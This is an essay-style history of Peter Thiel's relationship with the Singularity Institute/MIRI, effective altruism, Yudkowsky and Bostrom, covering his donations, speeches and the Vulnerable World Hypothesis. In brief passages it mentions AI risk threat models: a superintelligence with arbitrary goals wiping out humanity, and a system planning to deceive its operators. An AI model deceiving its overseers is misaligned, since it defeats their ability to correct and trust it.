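# Peter Thiel's turn against AI safety advocacy and effective altruism

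## Thiel, the Singularity Institute and effective altruism

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He was one of the first wealthy people to fund work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. From 2005 he supported the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that aimed to keep machines smarter than people from harming them. Twenty years later, he was telling audiences in San Francisco that those who warn of an AI catastrophe are helping to bring on the Antichrist. In Thiel's reading of Christian prophecy, the Antichrist wins power over the whole world by promising "peace and safety". His targets include the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the effective altruists, a charitable movement whose money has largely replaced Thiel's at the institute.

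### Peter Thiel

Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967, grew up in the United States and southern Africa, and took degrees in philosophy and law at Stanford University. As a student he helped start *The Stanford Review*, a conservative and libertarian newspaper. At Stanford he also met René Girard, the French scholar whose mimetic theory has shaped Thiel's thinking ever since. Girard held that people copy one another's desires, that this copying makes them rivals, and that a community divided by such rivalry finds peace by turning on a scapegoat. Girard, a Catholic, thought that the Gospels had exposed this mechanism by telling the story from the victim's side. Thiel is also a Christian, and much of his religious vocabulary comes through Girard.

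Thiel's fortune began with PayPal, which grew out of a company he co-founded in 1998. When eBay bought PayPal for $1.5 billion in 2002, his stake was worth $55 million. He put $10 million into a hedge fund, Clarium Capital, and in 2003 launched Palantir, where he is still chairman. In August 2004 he made the first outside investment in Facebook, paying $500,000 for 10.2% of the company. A year later he and two PayPal colleagues started Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. Forbes estimated his wealth at $37.7 billion in October 2026.

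Thiel called himself "a rather staunch libertarian" in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, a Reason interview that the journalist Ronald Bailey conducted in September 2007. Thiel traced his libertarianism to the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century and to reading Solzhenitsyn and Tolkien at school. He had hoped that PayPal would weaken governments' control over money, and thought it had to some extent.

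### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who never went to college, was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" is the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can predict what follows. Superintelligence, the more common word now, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

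At first Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. On 1 January 2000 he announced a plan to reach it through open-source software, with a target date of 2010 (*SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). That September, someone on a mailing list asked whether the new institute meant to study the Singularity or merely to believe in it. Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (*Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, 2000).

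The young Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly for two reasons. First, he feared molecular nanotechnology. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected it to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to kill everyone by default. He thought only a superintelligence that came soon enough could manage the danger. Second, he believed that a superintelligence would be moral, as he had argued in 1997 and later recalled in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If greater intelligence brings greater goodness, there is little to lose by building it fast.

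Yudkowsky gave up the second belief in stages. By 2001 he thought engineers should design benevolence into a machine, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the features such a design would need. But he still considered this a precaution. According to Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which had produced it blindly. The story gave him a third case, an imaginary device with no mind that forces a chosen outcome to happen. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. The definition does not involve morality, so a machine could be superb at steering the future and have any goal, including a worthless one. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded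 that it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky dates the full realisation to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he states the rule he took from it: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He also addresses the standard objection that a developer who slows down for safety will lose to rivals who care nothing for it, and admits that he used to say the same. He suggests that people who raise this objection find the thought of being overtaken vivid and the thought of killing everyone by their own mistake unreal. This point about psychology does not fully answer the objection, since careless rivals may exist whatever the careful developer's frame of mind.

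The institute changed course with its founder, and by about 2003 it was working mainly on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI and researchers now call alignment, the problem of giving a machine smarter than humans goals that humans could live with. It remained open to building such a machine. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the charity's tax forms, which until 2006 gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The purpose declared from 2013 to 2015, after the institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still included building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". So throughout the years of Thiel's support, a donor could reasonably see the institute as a safety project or as a very long-range attempt to build AI. An anonymous biographical note on Thiel at Cato Unbound,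 a libertarian web magazine, described the institute as one that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence".

### What Thiel gave

Thiel's support began soon after the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December he offered to match donations up to $100,000, and the fundraiser reached the full amount, according to Timelines. He joined the board of advisers in February 2006. In May he spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford that ran annually from 2007 until 2012, and he hosted the party that opened the second. In 2007 he backed a $400,000 matching challenge. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quoted the appeal for it, which mentioned both "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI. By early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and its staff told the charity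 evaluator Holden Karnofsky that $250,000 of the past year's income had come from Thiel.

Writers often put Thiel's total donations to the institute at about $1.6 million. The figure comes from the institute's own records. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, as updated on 30 April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and lists it among past donors. This is the best documented sum, but it may be too low, because the entry is for the foundation, Thiel's private charity, and does not show whether MIRI counted gifts he made in his own name. The matching offers cannot be added up to reach a total, because a match pays out only as much as other donors give.

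This was not a large commitment for Thiel. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, more than double the Thiel Foundation's recorded gifts to the institute over a decade. His reasons for supporting both were similar. He told Reason that he looked for causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would fund. Such causes, he said, had horizons of twenty to forty years, which was too long for a company, and were too odd for a university or a government. He described the institute as "a group of really smart people working on an important problem".

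### Bostrom, existential risk and effective altruism

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher born in 1973, also spoke at the 2006 summit. Its announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists him alongside Thiel and Yudkowsky. He coined much of the field's vocabulary, and in 2002 he introduced the idea of an existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The definition excludes a war that kills a billion people if civilisation recovers, but it might well include a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a much wider public to arguments that he and Yudkowsky had been developing for years.

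At about the same time, effective altruism took shape in Oxford and the United States. The movement tries to find out, through evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Its early members mostly compared charities for the world's poor by how many lives each could save for a given sum. The same kind of comparison led some of them to existential risk. Extinction would kill everyone now living and prevent all future lives, possibly an enormous number. By that reasoning, even a small reduction in the risk might be worth more than a large and certain benefit today.

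Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, would not go so far. In notes of a conversation with the institute's staff in February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly AI, if it came first, would be an astronomical benefit, but he doubted that the institute could do anything about it. Few of its achievements impressed him, and he did not accept that the size of the potential benefit made up for a tiny chance of achieving it. The staff said that they did not rely on that argument either. When he remarked that few impressive people had endorsed the institute, they answered that its two biggest endorsers were probably Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Peter Thiel.

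So in 2011 the institute was citing Thiel to persuade a sceptic from the circles that became effective altruism. Karnofsky remained unpersuaded, and in 2012 he explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. But he later led Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, and it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while listing its disagreements with MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a single grant of $3.75 million the next year. By MIRI's count, Open Philanthropy has now given $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation.

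The two communities grew closer through shared members as well as money. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and LessWrong, the website he started in 2009, drew readers who went on to join both, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls him a key thinker behind effective altruism. After the institute sold the Singularity Summit in 2012, some of the summit's character passed to EA Global, the movement's main conference, which a former MIRI executive organised in some years. But many effective altruists give to malaria prevention or work on the treatment of farm animals and have no special interest in AI. AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that research, regulation or a halt is needed to prevent it. Many of them, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have never belonged to the effective altruism movement. People in the two communities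 also disagree about remedies. Some have joined AI companies hoping to make the technology safer from inside, while MIRI wants those companies to stop. An accusation that is true of Yudkowsky may therefore not be true of most effective altruists, and vice versa.

### From donor to accuser

On 15 September 2025, in the first of four private lectures in San Francisco, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added that it was "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. The Washington Post obtained audio recordings of the remarks, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* discussed them alongside the history of his donations. Thiel stopped short of calling Yudkowsky himself the Antichrist, since "someone like" describes a type. The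 remark is still strange, because Thiel had helped fund Yudkowsky's work for roughly ten years.

Thiel's turn is less strange given what he said while he was funding the institute. In the 2007 interview, Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged humanity to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel granted that the dangers were real, but said that if virtuous people gave these technologies up, evil people would develop them, and that a ban could work only under "a totalitarian world-state". He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". His objection to Joy was already the political half of what he now says about the Antichrist.

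Yudkowsky's institute then hoped to solve the safety problem and see a friendly machine built before an unfriendly one, and it proposed nothing like Joy's ban. MIRI now holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment, and it seeks an international agreement to that end. The institute has thus moved towards a position that Thiel had rejected when he was one of its main donors. This shift cannot be the whole explanation for their split, however, because MIRI made an international halt its aim only in 2023 and Thiel's funding had ended by 2015.

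## How Thiel fell out with the Singularity Institute, 2013 to 2019

Thiel never announced a break with the institute. His grants stopped after 2014, and eight years later he began telling audiences that a group of optimists there had lost their nerve. Records and remarks from the time support part of this account. They also show that at the end of 2014 he agreed with the institute that nobody knew how to make AI safe.

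### Two summits and a last grant

In 2013 Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit, which lasted several days. One of its main sponsors was Leverage Research, a small nonprofit that Thiel funded, as he did the newly renamed MIRI. Holly Morgan, who had helped build two early effective altruist organisations, described his talk in a short post from the event, *Effective Altruism Summit*. Thiel argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies, which he called going "from 0 to 1", than from copying existing ones, which he called going "from 1 to many", or globalisation. This argument fits his stagnation thesis, that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970.

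The message was pointed for this audience, though Morgan does not describe it as hostile. Much of early effective altruism consisted of paying for more of something that already worked, such as mosquito nets, which is a clear case of going from one to many. Morgan asked Thiel why technological progress was good. She thought it probably was, but it had also led to factory farms and suffering animals in unprecedented numbers. He answered that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including people in poor countries. Her post does not mention AI, but it is only a couple of paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence that he left the subject out.

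Thiel was one of several keynote speakers at an effective altruism conference in 2013 and the only one in 2014, according to Evan Gaensbauer. Gaensbauer was answering DPiepgrass's question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* (2022), in May 2022, after a critic remarked that Thiel had once done so.

Late in 2014, after a lecture on his book *Zero to One*, someone asked Thiel whether AI frightened him as much as it did Elon Musk, his former PayPal colleague. A LessWrong post, *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, gives his full answer. He called himself "super pro-technology in all its forms", but compared general AI to aliens landing, when people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly, not what they meant for the economy. He worried less than Musk because he thought general AI was unlikely to arrive soon, and he classed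 it as a tail risk, meaning an improbable event with enormous consequences. But he also called it probably the one worrying area of technology, because "I don't think we have a clue as to how to make it friendly".

This was the institute's own argument, including the word "friendly". Thiel differed only in worrying less, because he thought the danger was remote. One commenter objected that such reasoning confuses how dangerous a machine would be with how soon it will come. That is correct, since a delay does not in itself make a machine friendly, but it may still be sensible to worry less about a remote danger than a near one. Remoteness was also no reason for Thiel to stop giving, since he had told *Reason* magazine that he looked for distant causes.

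He had raised the same worry with people who were building AI. In his 2012 Stanford class on startups, he asked two of them whether they thought it would "all fundamentally work out". One of them, Scott Brown, said yes, provided developers treated their work with the reverence due to bombs or super-viruses. The LessWrong post that reproduces the exchange, *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class*, expresses doubt that anyone in the field was working that way.

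The Thiel Foundation was still funding MIRI in 2014. Its *Form 990-PF* (2015), the tax return for that year, lists $250,000 for MIRI and $400,000 for Leverage Research. The MIRI grant seems to have been Thiel's last to the institute, because MIRI's page of top contributors lists the foundation as a past supporter, a category for donors who have given less than $500 since the start of 2015. The same tax return lists stipends from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to skip or leave university. One went to Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who has since given MIRI more than three times what the foundation gave. Another went to Christopher Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

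### "From transhumanism to Luddite"

Thiel gave his account in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (New Savanna, 2023) transcribes the passage from the video. Thiel said that around 2003 people already thought a machine as smart as a human would be dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but what they said about AI was still hopeful. The Singularity Institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", meaning that it wanted faster progress. By 2015 he had got back in touch with people from those years, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as they once had. He said the whole thing had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the festival in the Nevada desert.

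Thiel summed up the change as a shift "from transhumanism to Luddite". Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the word now covers anyone who opposes new technology. By his account, Thiel only suspected this shift for some years, until a post that Yudkowsky published in April 2022 about helping humanity to "die with dignity" confirmed it. He read part of the post aloud to the students.

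He had already used that post at least once. The programme of Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) lists his talk "The End of the Future" for 4 November 2022. A hostile, pseudonymous review, agoat4zazzie's *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, describes the Oxford speech as a remake of that talk, with Yudkowsky's post in both. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also spoke at the conference, heard a softer message in the Stanford talk and suggested in Marginal Revolution's *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022) thinking of it as Thiel's "concessions to Greta".

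Thiel's complaint is that the institute's balance between speed and care shifted toward care, and that he noticed this around 2015. He does not say that the institute hid its interest in safety from him. In his own account, the worry about friendliness was there at the start, along with the need to be "a little bit careful". The fact that the institute had made safety its main work by about 2003, before he gave it anything, therefore does not refute his complaint.

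One version of the story does not come from Thiel. Gaensbauer's answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, written six months before the Stanford talk, gave much the same reason for the end of the grants: Thiel had come to disagree with MIRI's pessimism about what advanced AI would do to the long-term future. Gaensbauer also said that Thiel kept funding Leverage Research, which by 2019 had stopped calling itself an effective altruist organisation. He cites no source for Thiel's motive and may have been repeating common talk in the community, though he can hardly have got it from speeches Thiel had not yet given.

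### What had changed by 2015

The institute's aims changed while Thiel was funding it. Timelines collects the statements of purpose from the institute's tax forms. From 2007 to 2009, its stated purpose was "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. From 2010, it was to develop "the theory and particulars" of such a machine and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013, building one had dropped to the last item in the statement.

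The institute did support work on building AI in its early years. In 2008 it gave a grant that helped to found OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI run by the institute's research director, Ben Goertzel. The institute then lost interest in the project, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Thiel's memory therefore has some basis, but the date does not fit. The institute had given up building AI by 2010, or by 2013 at the latest, and Thiel's foundation gave it more money in 2014.

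The institute had also given up its Singularity Summits, which were arguably the most transhumanist part of its work. At the 2009 summit, according to The New Atlantis, Thiel sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, and said that once he had found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". The institute sold the summits in December 2012 and announced a few months later that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Someone who had known it mainly through the summits might well have been disappointed by the new MIRI.

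MIRI's work in 2015, however, did not obviously resemble that of a camp of escapists. It held six short workshops that year on subjects such as logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. That summer its new executive director, Nate Soares (2015), opened a fundraiser by describing it as a nonprofit working on "technical obstacles to designing beneficial smarter-than-human" AI. The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had ever raised in one campaign. In *2015 in review* (2016), Malo Bourgon recalled that rising interest in AI safety had suggested the institute could accelerate its plans. Those plans were for safety research, which is not what Thiel means by acceleration. Thiel may have meant the looser crowd around the institute, but there are no records of its parties and shared houses against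 which to check that version of his remark.

Better evidence for Thiel's suspicion comes from Yudkowsky himself. In a June 2013 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky asked whether worlds with slower economic growth had a better chance of getting friendly AI, and he leaned towards yes. He reasoned that growth helps ordinary AI research more than safety work, because ordinary research speeds up readily with more people and money, while safety depends on a few people thinking through one problem after another. He did not propose slowing the economy, and he said the conclusion went against his upbringing. But Thiel regards stagnation as the great failure of the age, and he would have found this idea close to heresy, coming from the leading thinker at a charity he funded. It is not known whether he read the post.

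The post that Thiel offers as confirmation came out on 1 April 2022. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then calls it a preview of something he may need to say later. His pessimism was sincere, however, and in June he published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, this time without framing it as a joke.

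In the post, Yudkowsky measures "dignity" by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds about one bit, and so does raising it from a third to a half. The measure is meant to give people a reason to keep working when success looks very unlikely, and to stop them from talking themselves into false hope or reckless schemes. He was scathing about how little current work might achieve. A forum thread about the speech, *Peter Thiel at the Oxford Union*, reproduces a passage in which the best one can hope for is that somebody at the AI company DeepMind gives "a highly speculative warning" that a system might be planning to deceive its operators.

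Thiel took all this as surrender, and told the Oxford audience that people who would not try very hard did not deserve much dignity. But in the lines he read out, Yudkowsky complains that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". He is asking for more effort on a technical problem, which a Luddite would not do. The post shows how bleak the mood at MIRI had become, but it is much weaker evidence that the institute had turned against technology as such.

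Thiel was right, though, about the direction MIRI was moving, and slightly early. Two months after the Oxford speech, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. MIRI (2025) now describes the same shift, from technical research on how to build superhuman AI without catastrophe until about 2022 to raising the alarm since then. But Thiel seems to have reinterpreted an uneasy feeling from 2015 in light of a position he could see in 2022.

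Thiel's account leaves out that his own opinions had also changed. In 2014 he said that nobody had a clue how to make AI friendly. Anyone who believes that, and also believes that AI may be coming, has some reason to want it later rather than sooner. Thiel avoided that conclusion by expecting AI to be far off. By 2023 he was treating the wish to slow down as a symptom, but he did not explain how AI could be made friendly. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, complained that he had presented no direct argument against AI risk. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the change of mood was a failure of nerve or a response to evidence.

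The money may also have stopped because Thiel had other, much more direct ways to back AI by 2015. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong transcript of a later interview, calls him a major investor in DeepMind and a founding investor in OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Those organisations were hiring engineers to build AI, while MIRI was proving theorems about it. A speaker's biography that SMU, a university in Dallas, used in 2014–15 still had him funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute", two years after the institute had dropped that name, which suggests that whoever wrote it was not following the institute closely.

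### Why Thiel called AI communist

Thiel next made news with his opinions about AI in January 2018, when he debated Reid Hoffman, another PayPal veteran and a co-founder of LinkedIn, at Stanford. He sounded more like a critic of the technology than its champion. He said that people who liked to call cryptocurrency libertarian should also be willing to call AI communist.

The comparison is about who holds the information. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin keeps copies of its accounts on thousands of computers, so no single bank or government can rewrite them. Machine learning works best for whoever can gather the most data and computing power, most likely very large companies and states.

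Unlike "centralised", the word "communist" evokes an old dispute about economic planning. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners cannot run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about local conditions. Market prices make use of that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a government could collect it and had machines able to process it, Hayek's objection would no longer hold, and the state might come to know more about its citizens than they know about themselves. This prospect worried Thiel, and he thought it explained why the Chinese Communist Party was so fond of AI and so hostile to cryptocurrency.

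Thiel did not think computers had to be very clever to strengthen state control. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as Antichrist*, quotes a conversation in which Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution suggested that he tended to "pooh-pooh" the importance of AI. Thiel agreed that much of the talk was exaggerated, but he expected computers to allow "more powerful Leninist controls". Farmers might be free to sell their cabbages in the market, he said, while face-recognition software tracked everyone all the time. He feared that this mixture of markets and surveillance could last longer than one would like. The essay also quotes him raising a similar worry about companies. He told an audience that if the next generation of large language models is the only technology that matters, a small number of players will control it, and he found that future "somewhat uncomfortably centralizing".

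The surveillance part of the argument is strong. Cameras and phones produced more footage and messages than any police force could look through, and machines that can look through them remove a limit that used to protect people. The part about planning is weaker. Hayek argued partly that much economic knowledge does not exist until people face a choice and a price, so a planner with perfect records of past behaviour would still lack it. The contrast with cryptocurrency is also less clean than the slogan suggests. A few large exchanges and mining pools handle much of the business, and police have used Bitcoin's public ledger to trace criminals. And an AI model can run on private machines once its developer has published it.

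Thiel later raised an objection himself. Speaking to the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024, he estimated that a new technology might bring the Chinese Communist Party an 80% chance of more control and a 20% chance of losing it, and that the party might not accept the 20%. He had watched it push aside Jack Ma of Alibaba and other technology bosses whom it had celebrated a decade earlier. If he is right, the party wants AI only under tight control and might even slow it down.

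If AI tends to concentrate power, a libertarian has a reason to want less of it, or at least to want it more slowly. Thiel did not address this difficulty in 2018. He could have found common ground here with the safety advocates, who also fear what follows when a few people, or a machine, can no longer be resisted. According to agoat4zazzie, he was still calling AI communist at Oxford in 2023, when he answered questions after a speech mocking the people who wanted to slow it. He could consistently call AI communist and oppose slowing it only if he believed that the power needed to stop AI would be worse than the power AI confers. He had objected to Bill Joy on something like those grounds in 2007, but he did not connect that objection to his view of AI in the Stanford debate.

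### Google and the Chinese army

Eighteen months later, Thiel was more concerned with who was getting hold of AI than with what it does to a society. On 14 July 2019 he spoke at the first National Conservatism Conference, a meeting in Washington of writers and politicians who wanted the American right to put the nation before free markets. He asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated what he called Google's Manhattan Project for AI, and whether the company's senior managers thought that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated them. He then asked whether this was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. He suggested that the FBI and the CIA should ask Google these questions, and that they need not be too gentle about it.

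He set out a more sober case on 1 August in a New York Times article, "Good for Google, Bad for America". He wrote that AI is a military technology. Leaving science fiction aside, he argued that existing systems for routine tasks such as computer vision and data analysis would be useful to any army, above all for intelligence and cyberwarfare. He contrasted Google's opening of an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017 with its decision in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. He argued that because China's policy of "civil-military fusion" obliged researchers there to share their work with the army, Google was in effect helping a rival while refusing to help its own country.

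The accusations in the speech and the article should be judged separately. Thiel produced no evidence that Chinese spies had infiltrated Google, and he needed some even though he phrased the charge as a question. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military. President Trump promised on Twitter that his administration would take a look, and within ten days his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that they had found nothing to worry about in the company's work with the Chinese government.

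The claim about indirect help had more support. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. The size of that benefit is harder to say. Google openly published much of its AI research, regardless of where the work was done, so Chinese officers could have read it even if Google had no laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory's main effect may have been to train Chinese engineers, some of whom would go on to other employers. Thiel also had a business interest in the matter, as chairman of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

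Thiel was accusing Google's executives and the Chinese state, not safety advocates, and his complaint about AI was that the wrong army might get it. When he told his readers to forget science fiction, he was setting aside the only kind of AI that Yudkowsky much cared about. He was not yet saying that fear of such a machine could itself be dangerous, and for some time he thought there was little such fear. In November 2021, according to The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* (2021), he told an audience that Larry Page of Google seemed to be working less hard on general AI, and that Musk, whom he called "a weathervane for the zeitgeist", had stopped talking about it.

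## The quarrel with Bostrom and Yudkowsky over world government

Fourteen months later, Thiel was treating fear of AI as a political danger. In January 2023 he gave the first speech of the Oxford Union's bicentennial year, according to WORLD's *A remarkable word of warning*, and the Union posted the video on 29 January. After discussing Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity, he turned to a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom. He found it boringly written, in agoat4zazzie's paraphrase, and objected that all its solutions involved some kind of worldwide restriction or control. He worried most about a totalitarian world government, which he thought might be worse than Armageddon.

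By 2025 Thiel's charge had become shorter and broader. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him describing Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Leaving the theology aside, this is a factual claim about what people have proposed, which can be checked against Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings.

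Thiel himself had already said in 2007 that a ban on dangerous technologies could work only under a totalitarian world-state. His point was that rivals will not all stop unless there is an authority above them. Bostrom starts from much the same idea.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

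Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which today would be over 8,000 people.

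The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present state of the world, which has three features. Police cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens. States have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. His threshold for devastation is well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

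A technology could bring this about in several ways. It could put mass destruction within anyone's reach, as the battery-and-glass bomb would. It could give a powerful state a reason to attack first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, so neither superpower could count on being able to retaliate. It could give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up, as would happen if global warming were several times worse than it is. Or it could have a hidden danger that even careful people miss. American scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

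AI has only a small part in Bostrom's argument. He lists it among technologies that might one day make it advantageous to strike first. In a note, he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Such a race would be among a handful of powerful actors, and he says it is unclear how watching ordinary citizens would help with problems of that kind.

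### Four remedies

Bostrom lists four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, make people's motives less varied, police them so well that they cannot carry out an attack, or establish effective global governance. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* complained that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" Bostrom's paper. The commenter did not say how, but it would be wrong to present the list as Bostrom's programme, because he sees only limited promise in restricting technology and changing motives.

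Bostrom is especially firm about technology. He writes that a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would do so much harm, through "permanent stagnation", that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. This is close to Thiel's own view. Bostrom favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. In another note he considers a "bleeding world", where delay does harm because people are dying of old age and suffering in ways that better technology could prevent.

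That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world income. The names sound satirical, and he does not recommend the system, but he says it would probably win wide support after a few cities had been destroyed.

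Global governance would restrain states. If a technology gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, a global institution could forbid its destructive use and send inspectors. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a superpower that could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would also suffice. If a single person could use a germ to kill billions, he argues, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

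Thiel is right that Bostrom discusses world government, and a reader who dislikes the idea will find much to object to in Bostrom's paper. But Bostrom considers such powers because they would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world. The accusation that he wants world government "to stop science" therefore gets his purpose backwards.

### What Bostrom commits himself to

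Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He asserts that only much stronger policing together with much stronger global governance could protect civilisation against black balls in general. He says this gives people a reason to want both, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not say whether that reason outweighs the reasons against them, and for now he suggests modest steps such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

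He acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. He adds that people who knew everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way, in which case, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress".

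People quoting the paper have sometimes made it sound more definite than it is. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II* of a later interview with Thiel, a sentence attributed to Bostrom is read aloud, calling for "effective global governance" to deal with "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". Bostrom's own sentence doesn't list these threats. It describes what would "reliably" solve problems of international coordination, and it appears in a passage about the limits of surveillance.

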